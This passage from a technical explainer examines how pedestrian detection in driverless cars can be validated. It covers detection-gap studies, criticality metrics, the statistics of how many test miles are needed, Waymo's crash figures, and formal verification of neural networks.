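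Shorter gaps can be dangerous at higher speeds. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* simulated highway driving in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. No runs did when perception worked normally. A fallback that slowed the car when detections became unstable reduced the collision rate to 9.4%. The simulated gaps imitated deliberate attacks, so the results don't indicate how often such gaps occur in ordinary driving.

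Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, varied the detection rate and the length of the gaps in detection separately. They replaced the perception part of the open-source driving system Apollo with a model that made real objects disappear and reappear at random. The simulated car followed another vehicle to a red light, with at least 30 runs for each setting. Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but higher rates did not reduce them further. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect. If the gaps were short enough, the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

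Frequent short interruptions were more dangerous when a pedestrian was crossing the road. In this test the system detected the pedestrian in every frame, but it sometimes lost the track and treated the person as a new object. As the probability of losing the track approached 50%, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it didn't predict that the person would enter the car's path and didn't brake. Uber's software had a similar fault in Tempe.

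A stopped car is already in the vehicle's path, so any single detection is enough to show the danger. For a person walking towards the path, the software also needs an unbroken track to predict where they will go. Engineers therefore can't simply take a permitted gap in detection from tests with stopped cars and apply it to pedestrians.

### Counting only the misses that matter

An ordinary miss rate includes people the car could never hit. Several measures try to leave them out or give them less weight. The simplest counts only people within a certain distance, as Feifel and colleagues did with their emergency-stopping range. But distance alone doesn't distinguish a person walking into the road from one walking away from it.

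Time to collision accounts for movement by dividing the distance to an object by the speed at which the gap is closing. A person 20 metres ahead of a car approaching at 10 metres per second is two seconds away. The calculation usually assumes that the car and the pedestrian keep their present speed and direction, which is a poor assumption for pedestrians because they can turn or stop abruptly.

Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, tested it on simulated accidents. It identified only 3% of the pedestrians the researchers had labelled critical, meaning those the car needed to detect to avoid danger. Their own measure checks whether the area a pedestrian could reach at 2.8 metres per second, a fast walk, overlaps with the area the car could reach. It also counts as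 critical anyone on the road ahead within twice the braking distance.

The new measure identified 45% of the critical pedestrians, and 96% of those it flagged were critical. It missed more than half even though the labels seem to come from a similar calculation of where pedestrians could go, which may have raised its scores. Another measure, time to accident, found 97% of the critical pedestrians, but only 9% of those it flagged were critical. A safety measure that omits critical pedestrians can make a dangerous detector look good, and one that includes nearly everyone is little better than the ordinary miss rate.

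Kaul and colleagues instead calculate how hard the car would have to brake because of a miss. For an object moving at constant speed, the required deceleration is

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(d - vt)}$$

where $v$ is the closing speed, $d$ the distance and $t$ the system's reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. Applied to a person standing in front of a car travelling at 30 km/h, the formula gives 1.8 m/s² at 22 metres, 4.6 at 10 metres and 9.9 at 6 metres, which is about the limit of a car's brakes. A miss that ends at 22 metres costs the passengers some comfort, while one that lasts until 6 metres will probably end in a collision.

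Kaul and colleagues scored each miss by the hardest braking required while it lasted. On one of their two datasets, which they assessed for cars and trucks but not pedestrians, 70% to 84% of misses required braking of less than 2 m/s². Dangerous misses were harder to isolate because the filter that selects objects that could reach the car's path has no map of the lanes. About 90% of the missed cars with critical scores were outside the path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. The researchers recommend using the scores to find cases to examine, but not to certify safety.

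A detection in the wrong place can matter as much as a miss. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that rewards a predicted box for covering the whole object as seen from the car and for not being farther away than the real object. On a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation, the paper reports that a standard accuracy score tracked collision rates in simulation at 0.70, and a combined score that included this measure tracked them at 0.925.

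They then trained an end-to-end driving model to pay more attention to the near side of each object. Its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs, but its standard detection score also fell, from 52.4% to 51.5%. A company choosing between the two versions by the standard score would have picked the one with more collisions. The change in training mainly improves how accurately the model locates objects it already detects, so it may do less for pedestrians it misses.

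Planner-centred measures compare what the car would do with and without the detector's errors. Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed the best-known example. As *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) explains, the method runs a planner once with the real objects and once with the detected ones. Each run gives probabilities for the car's position over the next four seconds, and the method measures the difference between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

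$$D = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

$P(x)$ is the probability of position $x$ given the real objects, and $Q(x)$ is the probability given the detected ones. Suppose only two positions are possible, before the crossing and beyond it. With the pedestrian in view, the planner gives a 90% probability to stopping before the crossing. If the detector misses the pedestrian, this drops to 10%, and $D$ is 1.76. If the detector misses someone who has no effect on the plan, $D$ is zero.

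Philion and colleagues also asked people to judge different detection results for the same scenes. The judges agreed with the planner-centred measure significantly more often than with the standard ones. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) objects that a change of plan doesn't reliably reflect how serious an error is. A detector's mistake might send the car into an empty lane, a large but harmless change, while a much smaller change could make it hit someone at the kerb.

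The score also depends on the planner. Uber's software did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk, and a planner like that might produce nearly the same plan whether or not the detector missed such a person. When Piazzoni and colleagues placed a pedestrian in the middle of the road, Apollo failed to handle the situation safely even when given the pedestrian's exact position, so the size of the perception error made no difference to safety in that test. Engineers would have to correct such a planner before using it to compare detectors.

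## How much testing would show that misses are rare enough?

Suppose engineers have agreed on a safety target, such as at most one encounter miss in 10,000 approaches, and the system passes every test they run. How strongly this shows that the system meets the target depends mainly on the number of tests.

### What a perfect record proves

Let $p$ be the probability that the system fails a single test. If the tests are independent, the probability that it passes all $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. A system with a high failure rate is unlikely to pass a long series, so a perfect record is evidence against high rates. Engineers commonly rule out every rate at which a perfect record would have a probability below 5%. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which is

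$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Suppose a car on a test track stops for a dummy five times out of five. At 95% confidence, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, because a car that hits the dummy in 45% of runs has a one in 20 chance of passing all five (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

For longer series there is a shortcut. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 = -2.996$, and for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$. So

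$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system passes 300 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. This estimate comes from dividing three by the number of tests, a shortcut that is poor for very short series. For five tests it gives 60%, while the exact limit is about 45%.

Engineers call this a limit at 95% confidence, meaning that a system with a true rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit.

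A detector that finds all 348 of Feifel and colleagues' foreground pedestrians could still have a miss rate of up to 0.86%, or one person in 117. Even that limit is optimistic, because the researchers chose each detector's threshold using the same 348 pedestrians. For Pai's target of two missed signs in 10,000, the formula requires about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss, but his sample of images would provide only about 2,200.

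Failures raise the requirement.

| Failures in $n$ tests | Highest rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | $3.0/n$ |
| 1 | $4.7/n$ |
| 2 | $6.3/n$ |
| 3 | $7.8/n$ |

After one failure, engineers need 58% more tests to support the same claim, provided they leave the system unchanged. If they correct the fault, they have a different system, and the earlier tests may no longer count.

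### How many miles without a death?

The same formula works for miles. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, 7,314 pedestrians died in US traffic crashes in 2023. Americans drove about 3.25 trillion miles that year, which makes one pedestrian death per 444 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill pedestrians no more often than that, a fleet would have to drive

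$$2.996 \times 444 \text{ million} \approx 1.33 \text{ billion miles}$$

without killing one. If it killed one person along the way, the requirement would rise to 2.1 billion.

The national rate isn't quite the right target for a robotaxi because it includes long stretches of motorway where few people walk. The rate on city streets is probably higher, so a fleet would need fewer test miles to show that it matches that rate. The order of magnitude of the required mileage is unlikely to change.

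Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this calculation famous in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. They used all traffic deaths, which occurred at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, and found that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the easiest of the three cases, because it assumes that nobody dies. To measure a death rate to within 20%, a fleet has to record about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance that the test detects the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Smaller differences need more data to detect, so showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

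Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale. Some of their assumptions are out of date. When they wrote, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million autonomous miles. By June 2026 its successor, Waymo, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. But Waymo drove those miles on public roads, mostly as a working taxi service, so pedestrians were exposed to the risk of a miss while the evidence was being collected. The large fleet therefore doesn't show what a company must know before it puts cars on the road.

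### Older results from aviation

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before. Their usual target for a failure that could bring down an airliner is one per billion flight hours. To show that a system meets it, by the rule of three, a test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure. That is 342,000 years for one computer, or 342 years for a thousand computers running at once.

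In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA examined possible ways to avoid this much testing. One was to use reliability growth models, which track how the time between failures lengthens as programmers remove faults, and extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli found that neither these models nor building software to tolerate its own faults could avoid the excessive testing.

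Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the matter from the other side and asked what a failure-free record allows someone to predict. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a system except that it has run for a time $t$ without failing, and began by treating all failure rates as equally plausible. The probability that it will run for a further time $s$ without failing is then

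$$P(\text{no failure during } s) = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

This is one half when $s = t$. A car that has driven ten million harmless miles, and about which nothing else is known, has an even chance of driving another ten million without harm. An observer would need to have seen 990 million harmless miles to be 99% sure that the next ten million will be harmless too.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". These papers argue that testing alone can't demonstrate that software is highly reliable, not that such software can't exist.

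A driverless car has an easier target than an airliner. At 25 mph, one pedestrian death per 444 million miles is one per roughly 18 million hours, about 56 times as frequent as aviation's one per billion hours. A large fleet can drive enough hours to test that pedestrian death rate within years, as long as its software and driving conditions stay the same.

### When old miles stop counting

Jones (2025) quotes Strigini in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion of the RAND paper. Strigini points out that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way it is used will change, but both change with driverless cars.

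Companies update their software often, and an update to a neural network can change its response to every image. Retraining widened one of the gaps that Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured, and a thousand tests of the old network would not have revealed the change.

The strict way to count miles is to start again at zero after each update. No version stays on the road for a billion miles, so this would make any claim about deaths impossible. The lax way is to add up the miles from all versions, which assumes that no update ever makes the car worse.

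Engineers can still use the old version's miles to support the new version if they state how sure they are that it is at least as good. Suppose those miles give 95% confidence that the old version met its target, and the engineers are 90% sure that the new version is at least as good. In the worst case, the 5% and 10% doubts don't overlap, so they add up to 15%, leaving only 85% confidence in the new version. More miles on the old version can't raise this above 90%, so going higher requires more evidence about the update itself.

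The test miles must also resemble those the car will drive in service. A car might never hit anyone in daylight but kill a pedestrian once in every ten million miles on unlit roads. If unlit roads made up 5% of its miles in service, it would kill one person per 200 million miles overall, more than twice the national rate. A company that tested it only by day could drive a billion miles without a death. The example is plausible, given how badly two of the three cars performed in Kidd and Spivey's night-time tests.

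More daylight miles would not expose this fault. The company would have to divide its operational design domain into conditions, estimate how much of the service falls into each, and test each one separately, which multiplies the total amount of testing.

### Starting with some confidence

The RAND calculation uses no information about the car except its mileage. In the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence before it drives. He prefers to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

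Bayesian inference answers such questions by starting with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updating it as evidence arrives. But engineers can rarely defend a complete prior, and an optimistic one can produce almost any answer. Strigini, Zhao, Bishop and colleagues developed *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which engineers state only the parts of a prior they can defend, and the method assumes the least favourable prior consistent with those parts.

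Suppose they can defend one statement: before any road testing, they are 90% sure that the car kills pedestrians at no more than a tenth of the human rate. Call the human rate $p$, the tenth $\varepsilon$ and the 90% $\theta$. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% at exactly $\varepsilon$, because a lower rate would explain a perfect record better. It puts the other 10% just above $p$, where the car fails to meet the target but can still easily go a long way without a death. After $n$ miles without a death, the probability that the car meets the target is at least

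$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

The initial odds are 90 to 10, or 9 to 1, and 95% confidence needs odds of 19 to 1. Each mile multiplies the odds by $e^{p-\varepsilon}$, so the fleet needs

$$n = \frac{\ln(19/9)}{p - \varepsilon} = \frac{0.747}{0.9p} \approx 0.83 \times 444 \text{ million} \approx 370 \text{ million miles}$$

That is just over a quarter of the 1.33 billion miles in the earlier calculation. The answer depends heavily on the initial confidence.

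| Initial confidence that the rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.45 billion |
| 80% | 770 million |
| 90% | 370 million |
| 95% | none |

Engineers who start at 50% need more miles than the RAND method would require, so the method doesn't hand out discounts automatically.

The main objection is that the 90% figure is hard to justify. It has to rest on evidence about the design, the training data and the earlier tests, and that evidence is hard to turn into a number for a neural network with no written specification. Engineers would also be strongly tempted to overstate the figure, because saying 95% instead of 90% saves the company 370 million miles of driving.

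The engineers' statement also fits a prior that puts the whole 90% at a rate of exactly zero, and a single death would rule out that rate. One death therefore reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, unless the engineers have also stated the lowest rate they consider achievable. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) added such a lower limit when they applied the method to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

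### Testing the rare cases more often

Most miles teach engineers very little, because nobody steps into the road. In a simulator they can make the dangerous situations common and correct for this afterwards, a technique called *importance sampling*. Each simulated encounter $x_i$ gets a weight equal to its real probability $P(x_i)$ divided by its probability in the simulator, $Q(x_i)$. The estimated miss rate is

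$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{miss}_i \times \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

where $\text{miss}_i$ is 1 if the system misses the pedestrian and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 is crouching, and the system misses half of the crouching people and nobody else. Its true miss rate is 5 in 100,000. Engineers would need two million encounters in ordinary driving to see a hundred misses. If they instead make half of the simulated people crouch, each crouching person gets a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. In 400 simulated encounters, a five-thousandth as many, they should see about 200 crouching people and 100 misses. The estimated miss rate is then 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 400, which is again 5 in 100,000.

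*Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) extended this approach. Choosing dangerous situations by hand becomes impractical when many road users interact over many seconds, so the researchers trained the simulated drivers around the test car to choose the most informative moments for hostile manoeuvres. They removed uneventful moments from the training data so that the network learned only from critical ones. They also drove a real automated car on test tracks among simulated traffic. They reported that the method evaluated the car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would. At those rates, 1.33 billion miles would fall to between 13,000 and 1.3 million.

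That reduction in testing doesn't carry over directly to missed pedestrians. The surrounding traffic was simulated, so the experiment mainly tested how the car reacts to other road users and provided little evidence about whether a camera would detect them. A simulator for detection has to produce images in which a detector fails as often as it would on a real street, and for the same reasons. The two cars that failed to slow for reflective strips in Kidd and Spivey's tests would probably have passed in a simulator that rendered the strips as ordinary grey fabric. Engineers can check simulated images of common situations against real ones, but they have few real images of the rare situations that are the reason for using the simulator.

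The estimate can also be wrong because the weights are wrong. If the engineers assume that one pedestrian in 10,000 is crouching but the true figure is one in 1,000, the estimate in the example is ten times too low, however many encounters they simulate.

A situation that nobody thought to include contributes nothing to the estimate. Koopman (2018) argues in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* that such situations may account for much of the remaining danger in a well-tested car. He criticizes the practice of driving until something goes wrong, fixing it and driving on. Whether this works depends on how the surprises are distributed, as an example with two imaginary cars shows. Both meet a dangerous surprise once in a million miles.

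The first car has ten kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in ten million miles. After 100 million miles, its engineers will almost certainly have met and corrected all ten. The second car has 10,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in ten billion miles. After 100 million miles, its engineers will have met and corrected about a hundred surprises, nearly all of different kinds. But about 9,900 kinds remain, and the rate of surprises has fallen by only about 1%.

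At the start, the two cars have the same failure rate, so engineers can't tell them apart by mileage alone, however high the total. They can tell them apart later by checking whether new failures repeat old ones. If nearly every failure is of a new kind, most of the danger is still undiscovered, and the engineers need a system that can handle unfamiliar situations in general.

Koopman's argument shows that a heavy tail would defeat this way of working, but it doesn't show that driverless cars face one. Retraining a network once may also correct many kinds of surprise, which the example doesn't allow for. Real mileage is the best evidence of how heavy the tail is.

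### Near-misses and minor crashes

Minor crashes and near-misses are much more common than deaths, so a company can measure their rates with far fewer miles. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) applied this argument to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove themselves with trained operators on board. That distance was enough to detect moderate to large differences in the two lowest classes of crash severity, but far too short for the two highest.

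If one encounter miss in 1,000 ended in a death, a rate of one death per 444 million miles would correspond to one encounter miss per 444,000 miles. A fleet could then test the claim in 1.33 million miles instead of 1.33 billion. But the ratio of 1,000 is an assumption, and engineers would need to count deaths to measure it.

The ratio of serious crashes to all injury crashes may differ between human drivers and automated cars, so the human ratio can't simply be used to estimate an automated car's serious crashes. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page, covering driving up to June 2026, compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance. The figures imply that about one in 18 of the human injury crashes would have been serious. At that rate, Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes would correspond to about ten serious ones, but it had about three. In this case the human ratio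 overestimated the danger, but it could underestimate it for a car that brakes well for the pedestrians it detects and occasionally misses one entirely. Such a car would have few minor collisions with pedestrians, and its rare collisions would happen at full speed.

Near-misses are also flawed evidence about detection because a company that finds them by searching the car's own record for people who came too close will not find the people the car never detected. It needs a separate source, such as human reviewers who watch the recordings or a slower, more accurate network that processes them afterwards, though that network may fail on the same unusual people as the one in the car.

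### What Waymo's miles show about pedestrians

Waymo has by far the most evidence from real roads. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance, Waymo counts seven crashes that injured a pedestrian and calculates that average human drivers would have had 93. That is 93% fewer, or one per 39 million miles instead of one per 2.9 million.

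The page marks the reduction as statistically significant but gives no confidence interval. For seven crashes, an exact Poisson interval, the standard one for counts of rare events, runs from 2.8 to 14.4. If the comparison figure of 93 crashes is correct, the true reduction is between about 84% and 97%, so chance is no longer a serious explanation for the difference.

The human figure is the less certain of the two. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It then raises the number of injury crashes, assuming that 32% go unreported. That percentage is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities. Even without the correction, the expected number would be about 63 and the reduction would be 89%.

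The comparison still isn't adjusted for time of day, because the mileage data don't allow it, and crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo also counts only crashes in which something touched its car, so a pedestrian struck by another driver swerving around a stopped robotaxi would be left out. The human figures exclude such crashes too, but robotaxis may stop in awkward places more often than people do.

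In *Rise of the machines*, an independent comparison by IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that companies must file with NHTSA about crashes between 2021 and 2024, and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

The study's evidence on pedestrians is thin. Over about 50 million driverless miles, it counted one reportable crash in which a pedestrian was hit, where the human rate predicts about four. The ratio is 0.24, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 1.69, so the data are compatible with a rate well above the human one. A different judgement about one borderline report would have doubled the ratio. For cyclists, the study counted three crashes, slightly more than expected, and the interval was again very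 wide. The results are consistent with Waymo's overall result but can't confirm the 93% figure, though a repeat of the study with the miles driven since 2024 could.

Teoh and colleagues also noticed that about half of the driverless Waymo cars in reportable crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect across several companies. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured somebody, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the share rose to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. This weakens the general claims about injuries but hardly affects the figure for pedestrians, who can be hurt whether or not the car is occupied.

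Other critics question the choice of the average human driver as the benchmark. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and as Teoh and colleagues point out, beating it doesn't make a car safe. The group Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's taxis and other for-hire cars, and reported that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but a significantly higher rate of serious and fatal ones. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects that finding. Professional drivers would be a fairer comparison for a taxi service, but Waymo has had only about three serious crashes, too few for a precise comparison. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance, so the results don't extend to a country road at night.

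Nobody can make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors. Companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo publishes its mileage, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that the other companies' crash rates therefore can't be known.

The 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of the software. Waymo argues that smaller portions would have too little statistical power, and says it relies on a separate safety case to decide whether a new version is ready. Quartz reports the same 93% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes for driving up to March 2026, but a figure that covers all the miles so far would barely change if the latest version were somewhat worse.

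### Deaths and detection

Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a significant result on deaths. At the national rate of one pedestrian death per 444 million miles, we would expect 0.6 deaths over 271.3 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 54% chance of covering that distance without killing a pedestrian, so even a record of no pedestrian deaths would prove very little. An engineer who started with 90% confidence, as in the earlier example, would end with 94%. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace it would need five more years to reach 1.33 billion miles.

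Fatal crashes of all kinds are more frequent, but the independent data don't show whether Waymo's cars are safer by that measure either. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Waymo's cars were in none over 50 million miles, which would happen a third of the time even if they were no safer than human drivers.

Even when there are enough deaths to count, some will be weak evidence about the car's driving. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after another car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

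The crash record is even weaker evidence about detection, because a collision isn't the same as a miss. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. According to KFI AM 640's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation* (2026), the company said its system detected the child immediately. If that is right, the detector worked but the car still could not stop in time. The NTSB is still investigating the cause.

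Most misses don't appear in crash reports, so a detector could get worse for months before the number of injuries rose noticeably.

Even if missed detections caused all seven injury crashes in Waymo's record, the rate of injuries from missed pedestrians is, at 95% confidence, no higher than about one per 20 million miles. This bound applies to the mix of software versions, streets and weather in that record. To convert it into a miss rate, we would also need to know how many pedestrians the cars met and how many of them the cars would have hit if the system had not detected them.

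## Can it be proved that a vision network never misses?

A test covers one input at a time, but a mathematical proof can cover every input of a stated kind, including inputs nobody has tried, so it might establish what no feasible amount of driving can. Programs called verifiers now produce such proofs for neural networks. Their value for pedestrian detection depends on which requirements engineers can state precisely enough to prove.

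### No formula for a pedestrian

The statement to be proved is easy to write for some networks. One standard set of problems for verifiers uses 45 small networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs describing the state of the aircraft. An engineer can specify a situation as a range for each input, then state which advice the network must not give. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three verifiers solved all 186 problems in this set, with about two minutes for each. The verifiers proved the statement in 139 cases and found a counterexample, an input that violates it, in the other 47.

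A 1280 by 960 colour image consists of 3,686,400 numbers, and no single one shows whether a person is on the crossing. An engineer who wanted to write a similar statement about pedestrians would need a formula that is true of those numbers exactly when a person is in view. Anyone who had that formula could use it as the detector and wouldn't need the network.

Researchers get around this by starting from an image in which an annotator has marked the person. They assume that a small enough change to the pixels leaves the person in place, and try to prove that the detector still finds them after any such change. This property is called *local robustness*. For a detector $f$, an image $x$ and the annotator's box $b^*$, it requires that

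$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon, \text{ some box } b \text{ in } f(x') \text{ has}$$
$$\text{class}(b) = \text{pedestrian}, \quad \text{IoU}(b, b^*) \ge t, \quad \text{score}(b) > \tau$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, $t$ is the required overlap and $\tau$ is the confidence threshold. If $\varepsilon$ is one step on the camera's 256-level scale, each value can fall by one, stay the same or rise by one. A single proof then covers up to $3^{3{,}686{,}400}$ images, a number with about 1.76 million digits.

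The property covers the original image too, so it fails if the detector misses the person there. A verifier can therefore only show that a detection in the original image also holds for neighbouring images. It provides no information about a person who isn't in the labelled set.

### How a verifier works

Most detector networks alternate weighted sums with a simple function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a tiny network computes a pedestrian score from two pixel values:

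$$s = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

In the original image both values are 0.5, so the score is 1. The verifier must calculate the lowest possible score when each value can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which carries a lowest and a highest value through each step. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and ReLU leaves it unchanged. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.2. The score is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This is enough to prove that the detector reports the person at a threshold of 0.5, but too low to prove it at 0.7.

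The bound of 0.6 is too pessimistic. It combines the lowest sum, which needs both values to be 0.4, with the highest difference, which needs $x_1$ to be 0.6, but $x_1$ can't be 0.4 and 0.6 at once. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains that interval arithmetic ignores such dependencies, so its ranges tend to widen with every layer.

Most verifiers reduce the problem by carrying formulas through the network instead of plain ranges, a method called linear bound propagation. Between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU($d$) never rises above the straight line $0.5d + 0.1$. Putting this line in place of the second ReLU gives

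$$s \ge (x_1 + x_2) - 0.5(x_1 - x_2) - 0.1 = 0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.1 \ge 0.7$$

This is better than 0.6 but still just short, because the score has to be above the threshold of 0.7.

The verifier can now split the problem by the sign of $x_1 - x_2$. If the difference is negative, the second ReLU outputs zero and the score is $x_1 + x_2$, which is at least 0.8. If it is zero or positive, the second ReLU leaves it unchanged and the score is $(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$, which is also at least 0.8. The true minimum is therefore 0.8, which proves that the score stays above the threshold of 0.7.

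Verifiers apply the same procedure, called *branch and bound*, to large networks. They compute a bound, and if it is too loose for a proof, they split one undecided neuron into its two cases and compute a bound for each. They drop the cases they have proved and keep splitting the rest. The search ends when no cases remain, when the verifier finds a counterexample, or when time runs out.

Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases to check. Fifty of them could produce $2^{50}$ cases, or about $10^{15}$, which would take a computer 36 years to check at a million a second. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as a large family of logical puzzles for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

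One set of problems in the 2026 competition illustrates the connection by turning logical formulas into networks. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ each be 0 for false or 1 for true. A neuron can check the condition "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" by computing ReLU($1 - a - b - (1 - c)$), which is 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails. With one such neuron for each condition, finding an input that makes the network produce a certain output means finding values that satisfy every condition in the formula. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve every such formula quickly.

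The worst case isn't the usual one, though. Four verifiers solved all 100 of these problems, some of which had up to 100 variables.

### The state of the art in 2026

The competition gives each verifier a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The verifier α,β-CROWN won in 2025 and 2026. It runs on graphics processors and combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. Its 2026 results include several image networks.

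| Problem set | Input values that can vary | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced YOLO detector | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Traffic-sign detector (CCTSDB) | 2 | 39 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace detector | 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

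The reduced YOLO problems come closest to the property a pedestrian detector needs. The verifier must prove that, whatever the noise, at least one box still predicts the same object with a score above the threshold. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN proved 61 of 72. A rival verifier reported 71 that year, but it can fall back on a method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

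Most of this success seems to come from splitting. In 2026, a deliberately simple verifier that computes linear bounds but never splits solved only eight of the 72 problems.

The detector is much simpler than one in a car. Its designers replaced most of YOLOv2 with a far smaller network to make verification easier. Its images measure 52 by 52 pixels, while those from the camera in the crossing study by Gauerhof and colleagues have about 450 times as many pixels. If that camera's image were shrunk to 52 pixels high, a pedestrian 50 pixels tall would be less than three pixels tall. The property applies to the network's raw output, before the step that removes duplicate boxes.

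The Collins Aerospace detector has 1.8 million weights and an input about a third the size of that camera's image. Four verifiers found counterexamples to all six of its problems, and none produced a proof. A counterexample is a single bad image, so verifiers can often find one for networks that are too large for proofs.

A network's size makes proof harder, but the number of neurons that the permitted change leaves undecided matters more. VGG-16 has 138 million weights, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its problems, which range from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel. In the CCTSDB detector, only two numbers can vary, and four verifiers solved every problem.

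The traffic-sign classifiers show that high accuracy doesn't imply robustness. The best of the three networks recognised 96% of German signs, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for at least 36 of the 45 combinations of network, image and noise level, and for 43 in 2025.

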